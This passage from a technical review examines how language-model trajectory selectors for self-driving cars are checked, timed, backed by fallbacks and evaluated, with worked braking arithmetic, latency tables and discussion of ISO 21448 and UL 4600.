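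Even with 80.6% accuracy, the critic can raise many false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates would collide and that the critic is equally accurate on safe and unsafe candidates. It would catch about 16 of the collisions but also flag about 190 safe candidates, so only 8% of its warnings would be right.

When choosing among four trajectories from the planner AdaThinkDrive, it raised the NAVSIM score only modestly, from 90.3 to 90.5, while always choosing the best one would have scored 93.0. The progress score rose from 84.4 to 87.1, but the safety scores fell slightly, from 98.4 to 98.0 for avoiding collisions and from 97.8 to 97.5 for staying on the road.

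Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Judge, Then Drive*, use one VLA as both driver and critic. It generates a trajectory, checks it for six kinds of risk, such as a collision or running a red light, suggests a change, and then generates a revised trajectory. The researchers trained the critic on 12.9 million trajectories, most of which they made by adding errors such as wrong speeds, sideways shifts and collisions to the reference trajectories in their dataset.

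In closed-loop CARLA tests, the system successfully completed 73.33% of 220 short routes, compared with 67.27% for the best earlier systems in the comparison. But the car drives the revised trajectory without a second critique, so an engineer would still need to check it separately.

Yang and colleagues also derive a condition under which the revision is certain to help. Let $Q_0$ be the quality of the first trajectory and $Q^*$ the best possible quality. If the critic closes at least a fraction $\beta$ of the gap on every training trajectory, the revision improves a new trajectory whenever

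$$\beta(Q^* - Q_0) > \rho\, L_Q(1 - \beta + L_C)$$

where $\rho$ is the distance from the new trajectory to the nearest training trajectory. $L_Q$ and $L_C$ limit how quickly quality and the critic's revisions can change as a trajectory changes. The further a trajectory is from the training examples, the harder the condition is to meet. The researchers measured an average $\beta$ of about 0.1. If the first trajectory scored 60 and the best possible score was 100, the left side would be only 4 points. An average also doesn't show that the critic improves every training trajectory, which the condition requires.

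### When selector and checker make the same mistake

A second opinion is useful only if it is right when the first one is wrong. The chance that the car drives a bad trajectory is

$$P(\text{selector wrong}) \times P(\text{checker misses it} \mid \text{selector wrong})$$

A checker helps less when it shares the selector's errors, just as a long list of candidates helps less when the candidates share errors. If a selector is wrong in 10% of scenes and a checker independently misses 10% of bad trajectories, a bad trajectory gets past the checker in 1% of scenes. If half of the selector's errors come from an object missing from features that both components use, and the checker misses all of those errors and 10% of the rest, the rate rises to 5.5%.

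Many learned checkers share features with the component they check. The *AlpaSafe* selector takes its scene summary from Alpamayo, the model that generated the candidates. If Alpamayo failed to detect the cyclist, the summary may omit the cyclist, and the selector has no camera input of its own. In the system of He and colleagues, the safety gate and the main scorer use the same features for each candidate. Yang and colleagues reuse the whole model as the critic, with extra trained parameters.

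A separate model removes only some of this dependence. The *DriveReward* critic has its own network, but it uses only the front camera, so it can't detect a car approaching from behind. Separate networks can also share errors through their training data. If two networks learn from drives in which cyclists at the kerb nearly always stopped, both may accept A even if their designs have nothing in common. For traffic rules, the critic was trained on a larger VLM's judgements, so its 97.6% accuracy on legality measures agreement with that model and may count some of the model's mistakes as correct.

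The checker's task is also harder than its average accuracy suggests. The selector has already rejected most of the obviously bad candidates, so the bad ones it chooses tend to look good. *DriveSuprim* shows that learned scorers do worst on such trajectories.

### What would count as evidence of independence

The most direct evidence that the checker and selector share a weakness is the checker's miss rate on the selector's mistakes. An engineer can collect scenes in which the selector chose a bad trajectory and count how many of those choices the checker rejects. The comparison group should contain trajectories that are equally hard to recognize as bad but that the selector did not choose. If the checker rejects 180 of 200 trajectories in the comparison group but only 110 of 200 that the selector chose, the two probably share a weakness.

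Such a test needs many mistakes to be precise. With the 78 or so failures in the AlpaSim experiment, a measured rejection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. *AlpaSafe*, *MindDrive* and the safety-gate study report overall results, which don't show how often one component caught another's errors.

Engineers can also test the checker by creating faults. They can delete the cyclist from the selector's input but not from the checker's, and see whether the checker rejects A. They can then hide the cyclist in the camera image that both use. If both accept A, a second sensor would help more than a second network using the same image. These tests cover only the faults that someone thinks to create, so engineers still need the count of real mistakes.

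A selector and a checker are more likely to make independent errors if they use different networks, sensors and training data. Ang and colleagues found that two planners with different vision networks did well in different kinds of scenes, which suggests that design differences can help. But their experiment compared trajectory generators, not a selector and a checker.

Any such test should also count how many good trajectories the checker rejects, because a checker that rejected everything would catch all of the selector's mistakes but never let the car move.

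## Falling back in time when no choice is acceptable

A fallback is what the vehicle does when it has no accepted candidate trajectory or no answer in time. The vehicle keeps moving while the system looks for an acceptable trajectory, so even a sound fallback can start too late. Speed, distance and grip determine the latest moment to begin braking, regardless of how long the language model takes.

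### Triggers and responses

Four problems can trigger a fallback. The verifier may reject the chosen trajectory. The model may give no usable answer, because it named two letters or a letter that isn't on the list, or because the call to it failed. The answer may arrive late. Or the model may be too uncertain, in which case SafePath hands control to a human.

A late answer can also do harm, because the car may follow a choice that was right for the scene when the program wrote the prompt, say two seconds earlier. The program should record when it writes each prompt and discard any answer that misses the deadline.

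| Response | What it needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|
| Take the model's next choice | A ranking, and a check of that choice against the current scene |
| Ask again, giving the reason for the rejection | Enough time for a second answer, and for braking if that one fails too |
| Use a conventional planner | A planner that is already running, correct perception, and a check of its output |
| Continue on the last verified trajectory | A trajectory that ends in a safe state, and a road that still matches the verifier's assumptions |
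| Brake or pull over | Enough grip, room for the traffic behind, and a suitable place to stop |
| Call a human | A person with time to understand the scene, and a safe trajectory until that person takes over |

Some of these fallbacks work only for certain failures. If an action is rejected, a system that ranks actions, such as SanDRA, can immediately try the next one, but it has no ranking to use if the model's answer is late or unreadable. Telling the model why its choice was rejected may help if it overlooked a car, but probably won't if the prompt left out a cyclist. A conventional planner that uses the same perception data may miss the cyclist too.

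### How long the car can wait

Suppose the car must stop within a distance $D$. At speed $v$ it covers $vt$ before it starts to brake and $v^2/2a$ while it brakes at $a$. The latest moment to start is therefore

$$t_{\text{latest}} = \frac{D}{v} - \frac{v}{2a}$$

In the cyclist example, the car travels at 10 m/s and the cyclist's line is 20 m ahead. The last two rows double both the speed and the distance, so the car would still reach the line in two seconds:

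| Speed and distance | Braking | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s, 20 m | 4 m/s², as in candidate B | 0.75 s |
| 10 m/s, 20 m | 7.8 m/s², the limit on a dry road | 1.36 s |
| 10 m/s, 20 m | 3.9 m/s², the limit on a wet road | 0.72 s |
| 20 m/s, 40 m | 4 m/s² | already too late |
| 20 m/s, 40 m | 7.8 m/s² | 0.72 s |

If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and waits 1.5 seconds for an answer, it has only 5 m left before the cyclist's line. To stop in time, it would need to brake at 10 m/s², which is more than the tyres can supply. Braking as hard as a dry road allows, it would cross the line at about 4.7 m/s.

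The language model gets only part of the 0.75 seconds. If perception takes 0.1 seconds, a check like SanDRA's takes 0.03 seconds and the brakes need 0.2 seconds to build up pressure, the model has about 0.4 seconds. (The figures for perception and the brakes are invented.)

### How long language-model drivers take

Published response times range from well under that limit to many times over it. *AutoMoT* (2026) compares several driving VLAs, *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up Alpamayo 1.5, and *AUGUstus* (2026) reports times for a VLA in a real vehicle. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) times calls to GPT models over the internet from a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer for robots and vehicles.

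| System | Hardware | Average response time | Distance covered at 10 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUGUstus, no explanation | Real vehicle | 0.083 s | 0.8 m | *AUGUstus* |
| AutoMoT, full update | RTX 5090 | 0.117 s | 1.2 m | *AutoMoT* |
| Alpamayo 1.5, accelerated | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.151 s | 1.5 m | Li, Liang and colleagues |
| SimLingo | RTX 5090 | 0.430 s | 4.3 m | *AutoMoT* |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | RTX PRO 6000 | 0.717 s | 7.2 m | Li, Liang and colleagues |
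| AutoVLA, fast mode | Not stated | 1.07 s | 11 m | *AutoMoT* |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo with written reasoning | Cloud | 3.10 s | 31 m | Sinha and colleagues |
| OpenEMMA | RTX 5090 | 7.68 s | 77 m | *AutoMoT* |
| AutoVLA, slow mode | Not stated | 10.5 s | 105 m | *AutoMoT* |
| GPT-4 with written reasoning | Cloud | 18.9 s | 189 m | Sinha and colleagues |

Five of the ten models respond within 0.75 seconds, but Alpamayo 1.5 without acceleration leaves only 0.03 seconds for everything else. SimLingo could respond once in time, but querying it again after a rejection would bring the total to 0.86 seconds, which is too late for gentle braking.

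Most of these figures come from desktop or server hardware, and a computer in a car may be much slower. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) measured two world-action models for driving on a vehicle-mounted Jetson AGX Orin. Its acceleration method cut their response times from 1.71 to 0.87 seconds and from 5.11 to 3.73 seconds. These models generate trajectories rather than choosing from a list, so a selector's times could differ. AUGUstus runs a VLA quickly on a vehicle, but with written explanations switched off, because an explanation of 166 tokens takes about 4.5 seconds.

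Alpamayo 1.5 typically writes only about 16 tokens of reasoning, but this takes 0.27 of the 0.717 seconds the model needs to run. Li, Liang and colleagues shorten that step by having a small model draft several tokens at once for the large one to check. They also reuse calculations from earlier camera frames, skip some of the steps that refine the trajectory, and store numbers at lower precision. With these changes, the average distance error of the best of six trajectories rose by about 0.08 m.

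Longer candidate lists can add delay too. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* that response time grows linearly with the number of trajectories when the model writes separate reasoning for each. They cut response time by up to 69% by having all the trajectories share one piece of reasoning and removing other software delays. The trajectories remained about as varied as before.

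The average time per control step can understate how long a car waits for the language model. The highway system of Wang and colleagues took 1.7 seconds per step on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7 seconds, but it calls GPT-4 only at every fifth step. If those calls cause nearly all of the variation, each takes about seven seconds. A car at the system's average speed of 34.3 m/s would travel about 240 m in that time. Wang and colleagues describe the delay as unrealistic for real driving.

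The deadline should therefore come from the braking calculation, and a timer should start the fallback at that deadline whether or not the model has answered. A faster model then makes fallbacks rarer, but the car's ability to stop doesn't depend on the model's speed.

### A fast detector and a slower language model

Sinha and colleagues designed AESOP for robots that meet something unusual and need a language model to decide what to do about it. The system works in four steps:

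1. Before the robot starts work, a small language model turns descriptions of ordinary scenes into embeddings, and the program stores them.
2. During operation, a detector compares each new scene with the stored ones. It raises an alarm if the scene is less familiar than about 95% of the ordinary scenes were.
3. After an alarm, a larger language model decides whether the robot can carry on or should switch to one of several prepared recovery plans. For a delivery drone, these might be landing in a field or in a car park.
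4. While the larger model works, a controller keeps all of those plans possible.

The fourth step relies on a constraint in the controller. For any two recovery plans $i$ and $j$,

$$u^i_{t:t+K} = u^j_{t:t+K}$$

where $u$ stands for the control commands and $K$ is the longest time the language model may take. All the recovery plans must begin with the same commands and may diverge only after $K$. The robot can therefore start moving before it knows which plan it will follow, and it usually slows down.

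The same idea works for the cyclist. Suppose the language model needs up to 1.5 seconds to choose between stopping and driving on. If the car brakes at 2 m/s² while it waits, it covers 12.75 m and slows to 7 m/s. It then has 7.25 m left and can stop by braking at 3.4 m/s². If it had kept its speed while waiting, it would have had to brake at 10 m/s².

In 500 simulated drone flights, with an assumed delay of up to 1.5 seconds, AESOP always reached the recovery area that the language model chose. A planner that kept recovery plans ready but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights. One that looked for a recovery plan only after detecting the danger succeeded in 15%.

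Sinha and colleagues also prove that the drone will reach the chosen area within a fixed time. The proof assumes that a recovery plan exists at the start, that the controller's model of the drone is accurate, and that the answer arrives within $K$. The last assumption is hard to meet, since GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average in the hardware tests, about twice the delay assumed in the simulation. They leave what to do after a timeout to future work, though a car could brake by default.

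The proof doesn't cover whether the model decides correctly when to fall back. Given text descriptions of unusual situations for an air taxi, GPT-4 with written reasoning called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones.

The car experiments tested only the detectors, in scenes from the CARLA simulator. The best detector caught 95% of anomalies and raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary scenes, but it was given perfect descriptions of the objects. A detector that worked directly from camera images also raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary scenes at first. That figure rose to 57% when its stored scenes came only from routes without anomalies, because it treated unfamiliar scenery as an anomaly.

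Even a perfect anomaly detector might not flag the cyclist, because cyclists near a kerb are common. AESOP helps with unusual scenes, such as a truck carrying traffic lights, but an ordinary planner and verifier still have to handle familiar dangers.

### Letting the model set the mode

Designers can also keep a language model out of urgent decisions by letting it choose only how the car should drive. In *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the model to switch between two conventional planners and to suggest whether to speed up or slow down. One planner is built for speed and represents other vehicles as points, while the other is more careful and uses their full shapes. The model chooses once a second and whenever the system detects an obstacle, while the controller runs up to 100 times a second.

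If the model answers late, the car still has a working planner, but it may be the wrong one. On a simulated racing circuit, the fast planner overtook five vehicles in 5% of 20 attempts, compared with 95% for the careful one. After a timeout, the system should therefore switch to the careful planner instead of keeping whichever one was active. The paper reports that all four tested models began answering within half a second on average, but they reason before giving a command, so the complete answer takes longer.

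AutoMoT separates scene understanding from trajectory generation. Scene understanding, the slower part, updates less often, and trajectory generation reuses its results, which reduces the time per trajectory from 0.117 to 0.037 seconds. With scene understanding that was one second old, the average distance from the human driver's path on recorded drives rose only from 0.322 m to 0.324 m. But that average is weak evidence of how AutoMoT performs in the rare moments when the scene changes within that second, such as when a waiting cyclist moves 2 m into the road.

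### Keeping a verified stop ready

The verified safe manoeuvre that Pek and colleagues' framework always keeps in reserve takes the language model out of the deadline altogether.

For the cyclist, suppose the system makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds. Each plan keeps the current speed for 0.1 seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s². To keep the arithmetic simple, the verifier requires only that the car stop before the cyclist's line:

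| Time of planning | Where the plan would stop the car | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 13.5 m ahead | accepted |
| 0.5 s | 18.5 m ahead | accepted |
| 0.6 s | 19.5 m ahead | accepted |
| 0.7 s | 20.5 m ahead | rejected |

At 0.7 seconds, the verifier rejects the new plan, so the car keeps following the plan from 0.6 seconds and begins to brake. It stops half a metre before the line even if the language model never returns an answer. If the model returns B after 0.3 seconds, the car can brake earlier and stop with more room. If an answer arrives after two seconds, the car is already slowing down, and it can speed up again if the cyclist has stopped and a new plan passes the check.

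The stored stopping trajectory depends on the same assumptions about grip and perception as any other verified trajectory. The controller needs its own copy of this trajectory and its own timer so it can brake if the computer running the planner crashes.

### Failsafe braking and the car behind

Wang and colleagues' failsafe mode takes over when every lane the language model suggests is infeasible. The car stays in its lane and brakes to keep a minimum distance from the vehicle ahead. It has to brake at

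$$a = \frac{v^2 - v_{\text{front}}^2}{2d}$$

where $d$ is the gap to the nearest position predicted for the vehicle ahead, less a small margin, and $v$ and $v_{\text{front}}$ are again the two vehicles' speeds. If the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the vehicle ahead at 20 m/s, with 40 m between them after the margin, the formula gives braking of 6.25 m/s². With 25 m it gives 10 m/s², which a normal car can't achieve. The printed formula has no limit for grip, so an engineer would have to add one and start the failsafe earlier.

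The failsafe also ignores the risk of a collision with the car behind. Wang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that their ego vehicle is designed to drive faster than the simulated traffic, and they note that a more cautious version could take the following car into account. On a real road, the ego vehicle can become slower than the car behind as soon as it brakes.

Suppose a van follows the ego vehicle, both at 10 m/s, and the van's driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The van needs 23.3 m to stop. If the ego vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², it stops in 12.5 m, so the van must start at least 10.8 m behind to avoid hitting it. If the ego vehicle brakes at 7.8 m/s², the required gap grows to 16.9 m. A van 12 m behind would therefore stop in time in the first case but not in the second. A late decision about the cyclist can put the ego vehicle at risk of being hit from behind,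 because it has to brake harder to make up for the lost time.

The car should still brake for the cyclist even if it risks being hit from behind, but the system should include the van when it works out how early to brake.

In the simulated lane changes, Wang and colleagues report no collisions with the failsafe and a collision rate of 23.1% without it. They give 17 runs for the experiment, but no whole number of collisions in 17 runs gives 23.1%. Three collisions in 13 runs would, so the system was probably run fewer times without the failsafe. The result supports having a failsafe, but it can't show whether disregarding the following car would be acceptable in real traffic.

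### Stop, observe, move

LLM-RCO, developed by Hu and colleagues, takes over when part of the camera view is missing and can stop the car temporarily. Its VLM chooses between two strategies. Under "move", it writes a short sequence of actions, each with a condition that must hold before the car carries it out. Under "stop-observe-move", it sets how long the car should wait and what must be true before the car moves again, then makes a new plan.

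A program checks the condition before every action. If the missing region has shifted in the image, for example, the program rejects the action and requests a new plan from the model. In one set of tests, adding this check raised the driving score from 15.3 to 26.5 out of 100 with one driving system and from 30.9 to 33.3 with another. Longer plans led to more collisions and rule violations, so a system that plans ahead to reduce calls to the model shouldn't plan too far.

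With bicycles hidden from the second driving system, LLM-RCO raised that system's score only from 36.5 to 41.8, far below the 71.3 the system achieved with a full view. The scores varied by about 7 points over three runs, so the improvement could be due to chance. The simulator's clock also excluded the model's response time, so these runs don't show what would happen if a car kept moving while it waited for a new plan.

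Stopping to wait is safe only if the car can stop before it reaches the possible hazard and the traffic behind can stop too. Waiting helps only if it brings new information. A cyclist hidden by a parked van will eventually ride into view, but if a camera has failed, part of the image may still be missing after ten seconds. The car then needs another sensor, a very slow approach or a way to end the trip.

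### Where to stop and when to call a human

The 2021 edition of SAE J3016, the standard that sets out the levels of driving automation, defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. Depending on the failure and the road, the vehicle may stop in its path or leave the traffic lane first.

Most fallbacks don't need to go that far. After braking for the cyclist, the car can drive on as soon as the road is clear. If the language model has stopped responding altogether and no other planner can finish the trip, the car should look for a place where it can stop for longer.

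A "minimal risk" stop still carries some risk. A car that stops just after a blind bend or in the fast lane of a motorway may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a narrow street may block an ambulance. Pulling over can avoid these problems, but the car has to cross space that a cyclist or another car may be using. The system therefore has to verify the whole manoeuvre, including the final position. If the nearest stopping place is unsuitable, driving slowly to the next one may be safer, provided perception and the brakes still work.

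A human can't usually help with an emergency that is two seconds away. Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, a car whose driver doesn't respond to a takeover request must wait at least ten seconds before it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. At 10 m/s, the car covers 100 m in that time, five times the distance to the cyclist's line. A system that hands over when it is uncertain, as SafePath does, therefore needs a verified trajectory for the whole wait and a stop at the end of it in case nobody takes over. A remote operator is more useful once the car has stopped, for example to judge whether a cyclist at the kerb is waiting for the car to go first.

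## Testing a selector before trusting it

A selector can look good because the planner puts the best trajectory first on the list, or because a verifier catches the selector's mistakes. To find out what the selector contributes, an evaluator can compare it with simpler ways of choosing, change its input one item at a time, and then run the whole system in simulation. A record without failures is stronger evidence when it covers more independent trials.

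### Simpler ways of choosing from the same list

Every method in a comparison should choose from the same candidates, since a better list can raise any selector's score. The scores in this example are invented:

| Method | How it chooses | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random pick | Gives every candidate the same chance | 60 |
| Fixed pick | Takes the planner's top-ranked candidate | 80 |
| Rule-based scorer | Removes predicted collisions, then takes the candidate that makes the most progress | 88 |
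| Language model | Reads the prompt and names a letter | 90 |
| Best in hindsight | Takes the candidate that turned out best | 95 |

The language model beats the fixed pick by 10 points, but a few hand-written rules would have gained 8 of them. Comparing the model with the rules is fair only if the rules use the same motion predictions that the model gets in its prompt. *AlpaSafe* does not include a rule-based scorer in its comparison.

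Hand-written rules can be hard to beat. PDM-Closed, a planner that uses such rules to rank its own candidate trajectories, scores 89.1 on NAVSIM in a table by He and colleagues, the same as the vision-language-action model AutoVLA.

In routine scenes, the language model and the fixed pick will usually agree, so only the scenes where they differ provide evidence about which is better. Suppose they differ in 100 of 1,000 scenes, and the language model's choice is better in 60. If neither method were better, the expected number would be 50, with a standard deviation of 5, so 60 is moderate evidence of an improvement.

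### Changing one thing at a time

A paired test runs the same scene twice with a single difference. The evaluator should write down the correct response before running it, as in this list for the cyclist example:

| Change | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Reword the prompt without changing its meaning | The same trajectory |
| Shuffle the options | The same trajectory, under whatever letter it now has |
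| Reverse the cyclist's predicted motion, so that the cyclist rides away from the road | B before the change, while A becomes acceptable after it |
| Remove the camera images from a VLM's prompt | The same trajectory if the text contains the prediction, otherwise "none of these" |
| Leave only A and C on the list | "None of these" |

Many models sample their answers, so the evaluator also has to rerun the unchanged prompt. If the choice changes in 10% of scenes when the prompt is rerun and in 12% when it is reworded, the wording has little effect.

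Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, built a similar control into tests of four driving VLAs. They edited the reasoning that each model had written, had the model continue from the edited text, and measured how far the new trajectory was from the original. They then subtracted the distance that a harmless paraphrase produced:

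$$\Delta = d_{\text{edit}} - d_{\text{paraphrase}}$$

They also blanked the cameras to compare these effects with the effect of losing all visual information. In Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision (for example, from "nudge right" to "nudge left") moved the trajectory 0.64 m more than a paraphrase did. Blanking the cameras moved it 3.28 m. AutoVLA and ORION responded more when the researchers deleted the reasoning or replaced it with filler than when they changed its meaning. An engineer who tested only deletion might have concluded that these two models were following the meaning of their reasoning.

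In another test, Manalu and colleagues erased the object that a model had given as its reason from the camera images. The model's new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, but its new trajectory didn't always match that reasoning. Even without any edits, Alpamayo-1.5's trajectory ended on the side named in its reasoning in only 71 of 155 scenes, compared with 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on a different dataset. The measure uses only the trajectory's endpoint, so a small nudge to the left on a road that bends right counts as a contradiction, which may explain part of Alpamayo-1.5's low figure.

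These models write trajectories instead of picking from a list. An evaluator can apply the same controls to a selector and count how often its choice changes.

A test can easily change two inputs by accident. *Instructions Before Actions* (2026) froze drives 15, 5 and 0 m before a stop line and gave the model each legal manoeuvre as an instruction, while keeping the camera frames and recent motion the same. It also imitated a parked car by repeating the current frame and setting the car's past motion to zero. As the paper points out, this changes both the images and the motion data, so it can't show the effect of the motion data alone.

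An instruction that the road makes impossible should not change the trajectory. When *GridDriver* (2026) instructed its model to make impossible turns, the planned distance hardly changed, but the trajectory shifted slightly to the side, which could matter next to a parked car.

### What scores on recorded drives miss

The distance from the recorded drive can penalise a safe trajectory, as earlier examples showed. A collision rate on recorded drives can also mislead, because the other road users can't react. If the ego vehicle cuts in front of a van, the recorded van keeps its speed and path, and the test may find no collision even though a real driver would have had to brake or swerve. Conversely, if the ego vehicle brakes where the human driver did not, a recorded car behind may run into it, although a real driver would have slowed down.

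The NAVSIM score has the same limit, because it assesses a four-second trajectory against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the plan. He et al. call their NAVSIM results "closed-loop", but *DriveMind* (2026) more accurately calls the benchmark "pseudo closed-loop".

Two planners can also reach the same total score with different strengths. PDM-Closed and AutoVLA both score 89.1, but AutoVLA scores higher for avoiding collisions (98.4 versus 94.6) and lower for progress (81.9 versus 99.9).

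NAVSIM v2 comes closer to closed-loop driving by adding a second stage. *CLOVER* (2026) explains that this stage scores the planner from several prepared starting points four seconds later, giving more weight to those near where the first plan ended. The final score is the product of the two stages. This tests whether the planner can cope after a deviation, but the planner still doesn't drive continuously. Version 2 also gives full marks on any rule that the human driver broke in the same scene, so a planner that breaks the same rule loses no points for it.

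### Different rankings in closed loop

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published open-loop scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test on 220 short routes in CARLA. It uses the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other.

Distance from the recorded drive predicted the driving score poorly. A smaller distance should mean better driving, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1 with the score. The paper reports −0.36 for seven systems, but the figures in its table give about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score. Seven systems are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

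The NAVSIM score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight systems. It ordered 25 of the 28 pairs the same way as Bench2Drive. But DriveSuprim and SparseDriveV2 swapped first and second place, and SafeDrive dropped from third to fifth.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's drop to overcautious driving, which can be penalized as too slow. Their data cast doubt on this explanation. SafeDrive had a higher NAVSIM progress score than both systems that overtook it, and the comparison uses a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately. The drop may be partly due to chance, because scores for the same model vary by about 5 points between runs and most published figures come from single runs.

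Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VLG-Drive*, report a larger disagreement. They tested four planners on 420 scenarios in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that rebuilds scenes from real recordings and adds vehicles that react to the car:

| Planner | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2, both stages | NAVSIM v2, second stage | HUGSIM (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLG-Drive | 88.3 | 31.8 | 41.0 | 25.9 (22.9–28.9) |
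| LTF | 83.8 | 24.4 | 39.2 | 21.2 (18.2–24.3) |
| DVGT-2 | 88.6 | 28.8 | 35.3 | 16.1 (13.2–19.1) |
| VGGDrive | 84.0 | 26.1 | 36.8 | 10.7 (9.1–12.5) |

VGGDrive and LTF are level on NAVSIM v1, but VGGDrive's closed-loop score is half of LTF's. DVGT-2 ranks first on NAVSIM v1 and third in closed loop, though its interval slightly overlaps LTF's. The two best closed-loop planners also rank first and second, in the same order, on the second stage of NAVSIM v2, but LTF ranks last on the combined score. Four planners are too few to show that the second stage is generally a better guide. HUGSIM's rendered images also come from other datasets, so unfamiliar images may explain some of the change in ranking.

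The intervals for VLG-Drive and LTF also overlap, but when Zhang and colleagues compared the two planners scenario by scenario, the difference was 4.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.4. This pairing removes the variation between easy and hard scenarios, so it can detect a difference that is uncertain from the separate averages.

### Driving with the verifier and fallback switched on

The final simulation should include the selector, verifier and fallback together, because they affect one another. The simulator's clock should keep running while the model answers. The evaluator should make some answers late or unreadable to check that the fallback starts on time.

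An evaluator should report the share of trips that reached their destination alongside the collision rate, because a car that never sets off has no collisions. In *Reason–Imagine–Act*, collisions were rare, but only about half of the trips reached their destination. The evaluator should also report how often the fallback was in control. If the fallback was driving 40% of the time, a low collision rate is weak evidence that the selector is safe.

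Overall closed-loop scores can also hide collisions. Under one version of the Bench2Drive rules, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the route's score by 0.50, and each penalty for slow driving multiplies it by 0.70. A completed route with one pedestrian collision would score 50, which is higher than the 49 for a completed, collision-free route with two slow-driving penalties.

To measure the language model's contribution, the evaluator can replace it with the fixed pick or the rule-based scorer and keep the same verifier and fallback. If the car then reaches its destination just as often with no more collisions, the language model has added delay without improving the driving.

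### How many decisions without a failure

If each decision fails independently with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ decisions without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still consistent with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$.

| Independent trials, no failures | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
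|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3.0 million | 1 in a million |

The GPT-4 highway system that used a controller as its verifier had no collisions in about 300 decisions, so at best we can conclude that its failure rate is below about 1% per decision. The test had 1,500 control steps, but each decision took several steps to carry out, so the steps weren't independent trials. Counting them as if they were would make the upper limit on the failure rate look five times lower.

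Even the 300 decisions came from only five drives. If the traffic in one drive was easy, it was easy for every decision in that drive. It is safer to treat each drive as one trial, which gives a limit of 45% per drive. *AlpaSafe* handles the same problem by counting scenes as its independent units, rather than decisions or simulated trajectories.

To support a claimed failure rate of one in a million, the selector must make about 3.0 million independent decisions without a failure. At one decision every two seconds, that takes nearly 1,700 hours of driving. If only one decision a minute counts as independent, it takes about 50,000 hours, or 5.7 years of driving day and night. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million decisions.

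A failure rate of one in a million decisions may also be too high. A car that decides every two seconds makes 1,800 decisions an hour, so at that rate it would fail about once every 556 hours.

Testing the verifier on known mistakes can reduce the number of trials. Suppose the selector picks an unsafe trajectory in 1% of decisions. To let through only one unsafe trajectory per million decisions, the verifier can miss at most one in 10,000 of the selector's mistakes. Showing this with 95% confidence requires testing the verifier on about 30,000 independent mistakes and having it catch them all. The calculation assumes that the 1% is accurate and that the test mistakes resemble those on the road, so the test must include mistakes caused by perception errors.

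### Repeating the tests after a change

Test results apply to the exact system that produced them. The evaluator should therefore record the prompt, the sampling settings, and the versions of the language model, candidate generator, verifier, and fallback. A company that supplies the model over the internet may update it without changing its name, so a fixed version is safer.

A planner's name alone isn't enough to identify a result. AutoVLA scores 89.1 on NAVSIM v1 in He and colleagues' paper but 80.5 in Zhang and colleagues' paper, perhaps because the figures come from different versions. The test rules also affect scores. Wang and colleagues report that Hydra-NeXt scored 65.9 under one set of closed-loop rules and 73.9 under another.

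After any change, the evaluator can first rerun the stored paired tests, which take little compute and quickly show whether the choices have shifted, and then run the closed-loop tests. The count of failure-free decisions restarts from zero, because a new model may fail in scenes that the old one handled. If the verifier hasn't changed, its earlier results remain useful, but the evaluator still has to test it on the new model's mistakes.

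### What ISO 21448 and UL 4600 require

Two standards cover this kind of testing. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise when a function is poorly specified or performs inadequately. For example, a selector might pick A because nobody included the cyclist's motion in the prompt, though every component may be working as designed. ISO 26262 covers component faults, such as a computer failure.

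ISO 21448 gives guidance on design, verification and validation for driving automation at levels 1 to 5. It also covers foreseeable misuse and remote operators whose actions can create a hazard. The foreword lists a new clause on the work that continues after customers begin using the function (ISO, 2022). ISO now marks the standard as due for revision.

UL 4600 centres on a safety case. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) describes this as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a specified environment. The developer might claim that a selector's wrong choices don't lead to collisions on certain city streets, and argue that the verifier rejects those choices and the fallback stops the car in time. The tests on known mistakes and the closed-loop drives would supply the evidence.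 The developer and an independent assessor both check whether the case meets the standard.

ANSI's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is written for vehicles that operate without human supervision, where nobody is expected to step in during normal driving. SafePath relies on a driver when it hands over control, but the developer of such a vehicle can't count on one to correct the selector.

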